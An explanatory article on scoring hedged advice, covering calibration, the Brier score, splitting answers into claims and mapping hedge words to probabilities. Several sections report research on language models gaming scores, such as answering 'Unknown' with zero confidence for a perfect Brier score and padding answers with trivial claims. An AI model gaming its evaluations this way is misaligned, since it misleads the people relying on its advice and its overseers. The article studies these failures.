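# Scoring expressions of uncertainty in advice when the truth arrives late or never

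## What it means to score uncertain advice

Advice usually carries some sign of how sure the adviser is. A doctor says a lump is "probably harmless", a lawyer "would lean towards settling", and a chatbot answers that a plan "might work". Scoring such advice means measuring how well the adviser's expressed confidence matched the facts. Weather forecasters can do this routinely, because they state a chance of rain and a formula can compare it with whether it rained that day. Most other advice is harder to score, because the adviser gives a word instead of the number the formula requires, and the fact to compare it with may turn up years later or never.

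A hedge is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "probably" or "I think". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge not only out of doubt but also to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) warns that hedges from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may reflect a learned style of communication more than any real doubt. Scoring compares what the adviser said with what turned out to be the case, regardless of why the adviser hedged.

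The unit of comparison is the claim, the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false, or accepted or rejected, by itself. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a salaried job for a start-up, and receives this answer:

> "The firm has almost certainly closed a seed round. It will probably raise again within 18 months. You would probably regret staying. On balance I would take the job."

(A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors.) People do ask chatbots questions like this. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 45% of the 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. A set of test questions in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) includes a category on quitting a job.

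The answer contains four claims, one per sentence. The first three get stand-in probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, because readers differ widely over what "probably" means. The fourth, the recommendation, gets no number because it is hard to say which event's probability it would be.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An adviser is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often their claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims they give 70% are true. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so nobody can tell from the job advice alone whether the adviser is calibrated, just as nobody can tell from one toss whether a coin is fair. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that an adviser who gives every claim 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though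 the listener learns nothing about which claims to trust.

That adviser lacks discrimination, which is how well an adviser's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. A common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a calibrated adviser who adds the same amount to every probability loses calibration but keeps the same discrimination.

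The Brier score responds to both. For one claim it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For N claims with probabilities p and outcomes y, it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A claim given a probability of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is true and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false. At 0.95 the two scores are 0.0025 and 0.9025, so a false "almost certainly" (0.95) receives nearly twice the penalty of a false "probably" (0.70). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an adviser gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

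Two hypothetical advisers who assess the same 100 claims, 70 of them true, show how calibration, discrimination and the Brier score are related. The first gives every claim a probability of 0.70. The second gives 0.90 to 60 claims, 54 of them true, and 0.40 to the other 40, 16 of them true. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has a discrimination of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has about 0.79 (counting ties as half). Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.15, and the whole difference comes from the second adviser's ability to distinguish more likely claims from less likely ones.

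### When the truth is available

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows the outcome. The job advice shows how often that assumption fails, because its claims differ in when, if ever, anyone finds out whether they were true.

| Claim | Working probability | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has closed a seed round | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | Available now |
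| It will raise again within 18 months | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | Available later |
| You would regret staying | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | Depends on an action that the asker may not take |
| On balance I would take the job | None | None | None | No event settles it |

An adviser may be unsure whether a startup's seed round has closed, but the founders know, and someone with access to the firm's records could score the claim now.

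No one can check yet whether the claim about raising again is true. A new round in month three would settle it at once, but it can't be marked false until the 18 months are over.

A claim that someone would regret staying is harder to score. If the asker takes the job, nobody can find out whether they would have regretted staying, so the claim can never be scored. If they stay, a scorer can ask them how they feel, but the claim doesn't specify when to ask. The predicted regret is also a reason to leave, so the more persuasive the advice is, the less often it can be checked.

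Even a scorer who knew everything about both futures couldn't settle whether the recommendation was right. Two sensible people could agree on the firm's prospects, the salary and the hours, and still choose differently because one has a mortgage and hates risk. A bad result wouldn't refute the recommendation either. If the firm failed within a year, the advice could still have been sound given what anyone knew at the time.

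Ordinary question-answering tests consist almost entirely of claims like the one about the seed round. SimpleQA, a widely used test of language models, has 4,326 factual questions, one of which asks in what years Santa Anna was vice president. The test's makers had the answers before any model saw the questions. Much of the reason for using such claims is that they are easy to grade. Every standard measure of calibration needs a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the verdict is easy to obtain for multiple-choice, short-answer, maths and coding questions. A grader matches the text, checks the final number or runs the code. Researchers who study training also choose such questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) begins its mathematics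 by assuming that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

A test-maker who included the claim about raising again would have to wait up to 18 months to score it, and by then few people might still be using the model. The test-maker would have nothing to write in the answer key for the recommendation.

### What a score does to the adviser

A bad score does little harm until people choose advisers by it or train a model to raise it. It then becomes harmful because it starts to shape how advisers hedge.

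In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers in effect aim for high test scores throughout a model's development, from choosing data to choosing which model to release. They reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for expressing doubt. On SimpleQA, this marking gave OpenAI's o4-mini a slightly higher score than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it declined to answer more often.

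Tan and colleagues tested the effect by training small language models to give an answer with a stated confidence, using different reward rules. Some rules penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The models' confidence shifted in the mathematically predicted direction, except for one model on one set of maths problems, where many answers were badly formatted. When the Brier score was the only reward, one model's accuracy on easy maths problems ended at 0.03%, against 95% when the same model was rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy collapsed because an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect Brier score of 0 if it is given with a confidence of 0. Late in training, models under rules with this flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. A rule that added a fixed reward for each correct answer kept accuracy at 95%.

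So worthless advice can get a perfect Brier score. Gaming is the general name for raising a score by a strategy that does not improve the advice.

Other training signals discourage hedging altogether. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that learns from human preferences to grade answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five graded a wrong answer stated flatly higher than the same kind of wrong answer with a hedge, the opposite of what a listener would want. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The experiment did not train a chatbot on these grades, but such training would reward a chatbot for dropping its hedges, whether or not they were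 warranted.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, addresses the opposite habit, in which a model avoids outright errors by writing that an awning is "possibly" red or that an object is "A or B". The method instructs its automatic judge to count such phrases as errors wherever the image is clear, and it cuts the reward further for each vague phrase beyond a small allowance. The concern was reasonable, because when a judge gave each description a single overall mark, the models made fewer false statements partly by writing much shorter descriptions and leaving more out.

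That remedy works because the image shows whether a "possibly" was justified. Someone scoring the job advice has nothing comparable for most of the answer. If the adviser says "probably" about regret, the word could be an honest estimate or a way to avoid blame, and a penalty on hedges would apply to both.

### No agreed definition for open-ended text

As of 2026, calibration for open-ended generation, such as an answer of several sentences, "does not yet have a consensus definition", according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. They think the formulas are adequate and the difficulty lies in defining the two inputs, the confidence and the verdict. Even where the definitions are clear, few developers report calibration results. The two researchers found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent families of models.

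The available substitutes tend to measure something else. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a study of methods for improving calibration, asks a model the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and treats each group's share as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten replies advised taking the job, the confidence would be 0.70. That figure measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and it doesn't take the word "probably" into account. The study's "open-ended" questions also had known answers and left only the wording of the reply open, whereas much of the truth about the job advice is unsettled too.

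There is less research on hedges than the amount of work on confidence suggests. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 papers since 2022 on how language models put uncertainty into words. In 61% of them, the models expressed uncertainty as numbers, and only 19% dealt with hedges that form a natural part of the answer. Ulmer and colleagues also ask whether verbal hedges need exact calibration, and suggest looking for versions of calibration that don't use probabilities.

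Without an agreed definition, anyone who scores advice has to make a series of choices, each building on the one before. The scorer first divides the answer into claims, then converts the hedges into probabilities, then chooses a scoring rule and decides how to treat an adviser that declines to answer. The scorer then needs the truth or a substitute for it, which may be an expert panel's verdict, a comparison with other answers, or someone's ruling on a later event. Advice that changes what people do needs separate treatment because it can alter the outcome used to score it. Before trusting the results, the scorer checks that fixed, uninformed strategies, such as always answering "it depends", do not beat real advice when run through the whole scheme.

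## Dividing an answer into claims that can be graded

An answer of several sentences is rarely all right or all wrong. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked biographies written by ChatGPT, about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Their remedy was to break each biography into short statements holding one piece of information each, check every statement against Wikipedia, and report the share that passed:

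FActScore = supported statements / all statements

On biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 statements and cost about $4 to check by hand, so the paper also introduces an automatic checker. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human score.

Much of the later work on long answers builds on this method. However, the formula has no term for confidence. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and rarely debatable, and they warned that the method doesn't suit nuanced or open-ended text, which includes most advice.

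### Grading the job advice

The advice about the start-up job splits easily, because each of its four sentences makes one claim. The grader then has to make each claim understandable on its own. Someone who reads only "It will raise again within 18 months" can't tell what "it" is or when the 18 months begin. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose adding missing context only if it would change the verdict. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker who found that Smith opposes regulation of something else would wrongly mark the claim false.

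Next, the grader removes the hedge from the claim and records it alongside the claim. A prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instructs a language model to do this without adding a negation, so "It is doubtful that the firm will raise again" becomes "the firm will raise again", with the confidence recorded as low.

Graders can match a hedge to the wrong claim. "The firm will raise again, probably within 18 months" expresses doubt about when the firm will raise, not whether it will. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used a language model to match hedges to the findings in radiologists' reports, and the model sometimes extracted phrases about a finding's severity or onset instead of phrases expressing doubt about the finding itself. The researchers checked by hand all 568 cases in which it had extracted more than one phrase.

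Many claims carry no hedge. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), one language model used no hedge in 67% of the answers it gave from its own knowledge, and another in 29%. About 60% of these unhedged answers were right, compared with 80% and 71% of the answers that the two models marked as confident. Readers might well take an unhedged claim as certain, so a grader who skips such claims would miss the ones most likely to mislead.

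The grader then sets aside value judgements and grades the rest. This can remove a lot of text. In a set of 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Metropolitansky, Larson and their fellow annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences they used for testing.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Hedge and working probability | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had closed a seed round by the date of the advice | "almost certainly", 0.95 | Checks the records now |
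| The firm will close another round of outside funding within 18 months of that date | "probably", 0.70 | Waits |
| A year after deciding to stay, the asker will say they regret it | "probably", 0.70 | Grades it only if the asker stays |
| On balance the asker should take the job | "on balance", no number | Sets it aside as a value judgement |

The grader keeps the regret claim because it is a prediction, but the grader added the phrase "a year after." A strict grader would drop the claim as too ambiguous, as Metropolitansky and Larson's software does when readers would be unlikely to agree on what a claim means.

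### A claim with a condition

Suppose the adviser had written, "If the market holds, it will probably raise again within 18 months." Software designed to split biographies into claims handles sentences like this badly. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) gave it a sentence from a medical answer saying that if some tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. The software returned "The tests are rare", which the sentence had not asserted, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the condition.

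The start-up sentence is most naturally read as a conditional probability, meaning that the firm has a 70% chance of raising again if the market holds. The grader should score it only if the market holds and otherwise declare it void. Two tempting shortcuts give different scores. Suppose the market has an even chance of holding, and the firm's chance of raising is 70% if it holds and 20% if it doesn't. The adviser's estimate is then exactly right.

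- Scored only when the market holds, the claim has an expected Brier score of 0.21.
- With the "if" dropped, the grader compares 0.70 with an event whose overall chance is 0.45, and the expected score worsens to 0.31.
- If the grader marks the sentence true whenever the market fails, as elementary logic would, it comes out true 85% of the time and the expected score improves to 0.15.

When a claim is conditional on the market holding, someone also has to define "the market" and what would count as its holding, preferably before the outcome is known. A claim whose condition isn't met is void and doesn't affect the score, so an adviser could escape grading by attaching conditions that are seldom met. Reporting the number of void claims beside the score would make this visible.

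### How finely to split

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and reach "California exists" through steps that each look reasonable. Very fine splitting also tends to remove the conditions and qualifiers that advice depends on.

Huang and colleagues compared three claim splitters on 300 answers from doctors on the web forum Reddit, which a language model had expanded into chatbot style. The FActScore splitter produced about 29 claims per answer, their own medical splitter about 14, and a stricter one called VeriScore about 4. Two annotators examined the claims from three answers and judged 14 of the 75 FActScore claims valid, against 28 of 39 for the medical splitter and 9 of 10 for VeriScore. That sample is tiny, but scores for the full set also varied widely. When GPT-4o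 judged the claims from its own knowledge, the same answers scored 32%, 70% or 82% factual depending on the splitter, a wider gap than the 29 points between the worst and best systems in the original biography study. VeriScore's figure was high, but it found no claims to check in 44 of the 300 answers.

A workable rule for advice is to split an answer only where the parts could receive different verdicts or carry different hedges. Under this rule, "the firm has almost certainly closed a seed round" is one claim, and "the firm has closed a round and will probably raise again" is two.

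### A hedge over a whole paragraph

Advisers often apply one hedge to a whole answer, such as "I'm only fairly sure of all this." Readers' doubts can be just as broad. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in text from a language model. The participants marked single words and sentences, but also whole passages on subjects they knew little about.

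Copying a paragraph's hedge onto every claim in it can misrepresent the adviser's confidence. Ten independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, have only a 0.60 chance of all being true. An adviser who is "60% sure of all this" may therefore be 95% sure of each claim. If the grader assigns 0.60 to every claim, the expected Brier score per claim rises from about 0.05 to 0.17, and the adviser wrongly looks underconfident.

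The grader can apply a general hedge only to claims that have no hedge of their own. If it's unclear whether the adviser meant the general hedge to apply to each claim or to all of them together, it is safer to score the answer under both readings and see whether the ranking of advisers changes. If it does, the ranking depends on the grader's guess about which reading the adviser meant.

### How claims combine

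Most facts in a biography make sense without the others, but advice often depends on how its claims combine. Suppose taking the job makes sense only if the firm raises more funding and the asker would also regret staying where they are. If each claim has a 0.70 chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 0.49 when they are independent, and could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 when they aren't. An adviser might be perfectly calibrated on each claim and still recommend the job with far more confidence than the two together justify, and scoring the claims separately would miss that mistake.

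The grader can catch some of this by adding the combination as a separate claim if the answer states it or plainly relies on it. Participants in the study by Mei and colleagues did something similar when they highlighted the relation between two statements, such as an apparent contradiction.

Omissions are harder to catch. Min and colleagues show an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Similarly, the job advice could make four accurate claims and not mention that the new salary is half the old one.

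### Adding confidence to each claim

Three projects have checked the confidence expressed in long answers as well as their accuracy. For *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to write paragraphs about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. Each of the roughly 4,000 questions lists the points to cover, such as a film's director and running time, and the correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database. To test a model's knowledge, they asked it a short question about each point five times and counted the point as unknown if every reply was wrong.

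In UNCLE's tests of long answers, models correctly stated between 79% and 96% of the points they knew. They expressed doubt about at most 6% of the points they didn't know, despite a prompt to say when they were unsure. After training on long answers, one small model, Llama 3 8B, expressed doubt about 40.7% of the points it didn't know, up from 1.1%. But it correctly stated only 57.6% of the points it knew, down from 81.6%, so the share it handled properly overall hardly changed (50.7% to 51.1%). UNCLE also records only whether a model expressed doubt, so "probably" and "I have no idea" count the same.

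Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, used a finer scale. They trained Llama 3 8B and another small model, Gemma 2 9B, to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They chose sentences over smaller claims because sentences need no splitting and are easier to read, although this gives a partly correct sentence only one score. One version of the training used a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident errors severely. For the tests, GPT-4o rated each sentence's accuracy against reference documents, and the Brier score used that rating in place of a true-or-false outcome.

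When rating fixed texts, Llama trained with this reward had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.057 on topics from real chatbot conversations, 0.085 on biographies and 0.113 on a third set. An established method, which generates several answers and measures their agreement, scored 0.145, 0.200 and 0.167 and took about 20 times as long. The untrained model scored 0.108 on the first set, better than the established method, although its confidence hardly tracked which sentences were accurate (a rank correlation of 0.09, against 0.57). A model can get a low Brier score if the text is mostly true and its confidence hardly varies.

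*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method that trains a model to reason about a question, list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, and then write the answer. The model can leave doubtful claims out of the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Discrimination rose from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 on biographies, where the Brier score also worsened from 0.239 to 0.268.

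Liu and Wang had to train the model for confidence and correctness in separate stages. When they used a single reward for both, about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They explain that as more of its claims became correct, the model could easily score well by giving high confidence to everything.

These projects are an advance because methods designed for short answers work less well on long ones, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues found in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). But all three grade facts that someone can look up.

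### Padding

Averaging over claims gives the adviser a way to cheat. Take an adviser who makes one useful claim and honestly holds it at 0.60. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The adviser now adds nine trivial claims, such as "start-ups carry some risk", each held at 0.99 with an expected score of 0.0099. The average becomes

(0.24 + 9 × 0.0099) / 10 ≈ 0.033

The score has improved more than sevenfold, but the asker has learned nothing. The Brier score is still proper, but a proper score doesn't constrain which claims the adviser chooses to make.

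An adviser can also improve the expected score, where lower is better, by being vague. "It will raise again within 18 months" at 0.70 has an expected score of 0.21, while "it will look for more money at some point" at 0.97 has one of 0.03. Splitting a safe claim into several has a similar effect. An answer with one claim at 0.60 and one at 0.95 has an average expected score of 0.14. If the adviser restates the safe claim as four ("it has closed a seed round", "it has raised money", "it has sold shares", "it has outside investors"), the average drops to 0.09 or lower.

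Language models easily learn to raise their scores by making obvious or repeated claims. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%. A version trained to repeat itself reached 78%.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to fix the questions in advance, as UNCLE does by listing the points to cover. A grader of job advice might ask every adviser for a set of probabilities, such as the chance that the firm raises more money and the chance that it still exists in three years. Padding then doesn't improve the score because it answers none of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also prevent padding, by making every model rate the same fixed text. But a fixed list gives no credit for a point its writer didn't foresee, such as a contract clause that bars the asker from working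 for competitors. The list can also include points that don't matter. Yang and colleagues took the properties that appear most often in Wikidata and had people check them, but a property can be common without mattering to anyone's decision.

Another is to weight claims by their importance to the decision. FActScore gives every statement equal weight, and its open-source successor, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps that assumption. With weights w, the score becomes

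weighted Brier score = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ

A sensible way to weight a claim is by how much the asker's choice would change if the claim turned out false. The weights must not depend on the adviser's probability or on the outcome, or the score will not be proper. Even with small weights, many trivial claims can distort the score. If the useful claim has weight 1 and each trivial claim 0.05, nine trivial claims lower the score from 0.24 to 0.17, and more would lower it further. Trivial claims therefore need a weight of zero, or a cap on their combined weight.

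Jiang and colleagues instead weight each claim by how informative it is, using −log P, where P is the claim's probability given only generic facts about the subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that anyone could have guessed gets a weight near zero. Their software, CORE, uses these weights to choose which claims to check. It never keeps two claims when one follows from the other, which solves the problem of the seed round being split into several claims. Under CORE, scores for the obvious biographies fell from 83% to 36% and scores for the repetitive ones from 78% to 22%, while ordinary biographies lost only about four points.

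Weighting the Brier average by the same quantities would work well against padding an answer with trivial claims. The table assumes that a stranger would give the useful claim a probability of 0.40 and each trivial claim 0.99.

| Scheme | Useful claim alone | With nine trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.24 | 0.033 |
| Importance weights of 1 and 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Informativeness weights | 0.24 | 0.22 |
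| Fixed questions | 0.24 | 0.24 |

But a claim can be informative without being important. For example, the colour of the firm's front door is hard to guess, but knowing it is useless. The filter also doesn't fix bad splitting. When Huang and colleagues added CORE to their medical splitter, it cut the claims in their three annotated answers from 39 to 26, but the valid share barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

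In its last training stage, CURE subtracts 0.6 for every claim, so a correct claim scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. This deters speculation, because a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.6. It doesn't deter trivial claims, since one with a 0.99 chance of being right scores 0.39 on average, while a useful claim held at 0.60 averages zero. Liu and Wang therefore also require claims to be relevant to the question, and a whole answer that fails this requirement scores −1. For advice, this leaves whoever judges relevance to screen out trivial claims, even though "start-ups carry some risk" is certainly relevant to whether to join one.

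## Converting hedging words into probabilities

The grader has listed each claim with its hedge, but the scoring formula requires numbers. The job advice example has so far used placeholders, 0.70 for "probably" and 0.95 for "almost certainly". For a firmer basis, the grader can look up the word in a table of human ratings, represent it with a range of values instead of a single number, work out what this adviser means by it, or have someone read the advice and make a forecast.

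Tables and readers show what probability an audience takes a hedging word to mean, while an adviser's past usage shows what probability the adviser intends. For example, a doctor who says "possible" whenever they are 80% sure may be well calibrated by their own usage and still sound badly underconfident to patients.

### Looking the word up

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on hedging words since at least the 1960s. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merges ratings from four publications into a table of 115 phrases, from "impossible" (0) to "definite" (0.99), with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter list, from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten, in one of its tests.

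| Phrase | Duan and colleagues' table | List used by Band and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probable | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Possible | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Doubtful | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By these figures, the probabilities assigned to the hedging words in the job advice are reasonable, though raising "probably" from 0.68 to 0.75 would increase the Brier score of a false claim from 0.47 to 0.56.

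A lookup table is public, takes little effort to use, and treats every adviser alike. Its main fault is that its averages hide disagreement among raters. Neither table shows how widely they differed on "probable" or "almost certain". In one of the studies behind the larger table, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. Duan and colleagues took the midpoint, 0.70, and averaged it with the other studies' values. Someone who hears 0.55 might keep the salaried job, and someone who hears 0.85 might resign. There is little reason to expect people to agree more closely on "probably", which means nearly the same as "likely".

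The larger table also has no entry for "probably" or "almost certainly", only for the adjectives. An adjective's value may not suit its adverb, since the same table puts "possible" at 0.46 and "possibly" at 0.38. Some of its rankings are even odder, with "absolutely certain" (0.92) below "certain" (0.96) and "quite probable" (0.60) below "probable" (0.68). This is probably because the table merges studies that used different raters and different kinds of answer, including direct percentages, ranges and a seven-point scale. The value for "absolutely certain" is based on 96 ratings, and the value for "certain" on 905.

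The values for opposite words don't sum to 100% either. "Unlikely to raise again" gives the firm a 0.20 chance of raising, while "likely not to raise again" gives it roughly one in three. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that combines 20 studies of human readers, and the same problem appears there, with the values for "likely" and "unlikely" summing to only 85%.

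### Whether models use the words as people do

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how far language models depart from human readings. They measured different things.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers, though somewhat higher ones for words like "unlikely" and "improbable". The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Few people chose a number close to that average, since some placed the word near zero and others near 50.

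Duan and colleagues looked instead at how often a model was right when it used each phrase. Their method, VOCAL, picks a value for every phrase so that the values together predict which answers are correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions, "almost certain" was 0.68, "very likely" was 0.36 (0.85 in the human table) and "likely" was zero. These values mostly show that GPT-4o's wording was more confident than its accuracy justified. The zero doesn't mean that GPT-4o uses "likely" to mean impossible, since it was one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues asked directly, and most of those gave near-human answers. VOCAL's values came from only 300 training questions per dataset, so the values for rarer phrases probably rest on very few answers.

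Fitted values are useful for deciding when to trust a model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, converting GPT-4o's hedges with the human table gave a discrimination of 0.41, worse than guessing, and VOCAL raised it to around 0.6. But a scorer can't use fitted values, because the score would be circular. If "very likely" claims came true 36% of the time and the scorer read "very likely" as 0.36, the adviser would look perfectly calibrated even though listeners still took the phrase to mean 85%. A conversion for scoring has to be fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes.

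### A distribution for each phrase

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each hedging phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value, because one person may use "high confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, and different people read the same phrase differently.

Their curves are beta distributions, a family of shapes between 0 and 1 that two parameters, α and β, control. "Maybe" might be Beta(2, 2), a hump centred on 0.5. To fit a phrase, they match the mean and variance of people's answers in a survey. Suppose a survey found that readers put "probably" at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then

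α + β = 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.15² − 1 ≈ 8.3

and since the mean is α / (α + β), α is about 5.8 and β about 2.5.

Checking calibration normally means sorting claims into bins by their stated probability and comparing each bin's probability with the share of its claims that came true. When a hedging word stands for a distribution of probabilities, one claim belongs partly to many bins. A "probably" counts a little towards 0.5, more towards 0.7, and a little towards 0.9. Wang and colleagues used 100 bins and got smooth curves that didn't depend much on where the bins fell.

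The Brier score changes in a simple way. Averaged over the distribution, it becomes

(mean − outcome)² + variance

In the invented survey, the variance is 0.0225, so a true "probably" scores 0.1125 instead of 0.09 and a false one 0.5125 instead of 0.49. The adviser gets a worse score for using a word that people read in different ways, which seems fair, because a listener who hears 0.5 and one who hears 0.9 haven't received the same advice. But the adviser may then prefer a slightly wrong word with a narrow spread. Someone who believes 0.70 would do better with a phrase that everyone reads as 0.60, since being off by 0.10 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while the spread of "probably" adds 0.0225.

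Wang and colleagues tried the method on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth, and took each phrase's probability distribution from a survey of how radiologists interpret it. In general, the radiologists were underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident with words like "likely". Individual radiologists favoured different words, which accounted for part of the difference in their calibration. The method then generates substitutions, such as replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may" when reporting oedema, a build-up of fluid. A radiologist can act on this advice, unlike an instruction to multiply their confidence by 0.8, but nobody has yet shown that radiologists would follow it successfully.

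GPT-4o's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.18 on science questions when it stated a number and 0.07 when it chose from 12 phrases. On questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, using phrases reduced the error from 0.52 to 0.22. But GPT-4o had generated both the phrases and their probability distributions, and these distributions gave better calibration than ones fitted to a survey of people. Someone reading "likely" in a chat window doesn't see GPT-4o's distributions and may take the word to mean a different probability.

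A distribution also needs more data than a lookup table, and the data must come from the audience the advice is for. Radiologists' readings of "likely" may be a poor guide to how a job-seeker interprets it. If each person surveyed gives only one number per phrase, the distribution can't show whether the spread comes from the phrase being vague to each reader or from readers disagreeing with each other.

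### The speaker's own usage

Someone who has worked for years with the doctor who says "possible" at 80% knows how to translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether language models have a private code of this kind that is at least consistent. They define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses the phrase:

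marker internal confidence = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

The sum runs over the S sentences that contain the phrase, and conf(s) is the model's confidence in sentence s, estimated from how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the value for "I think" is 0.70.

They calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets, told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, and dropped phrases used fewer than ten times. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. They then measured how well the values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences, on the same task and on different ones. They also measured how closely the phrases kept their rank order from task to task, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

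| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The code works fairly well on a familiar task but gets worse for every model on a different one. For GPT-5, the error rises from 0.11 to 0.26. "Probable" and "almost certain" are only 0.24 apart in the human table, so an error of 0.26 could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

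The rank agreement is high only when unhedged sentences are included. Most of these models are reliably more confident in what they state flatly than in what they hedge, but the order of their hedges is mostly unstable. The values also vary little within a task, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Liu and Cohan tried a system prompt telling four of the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, and it narrowed the spread further in all four.

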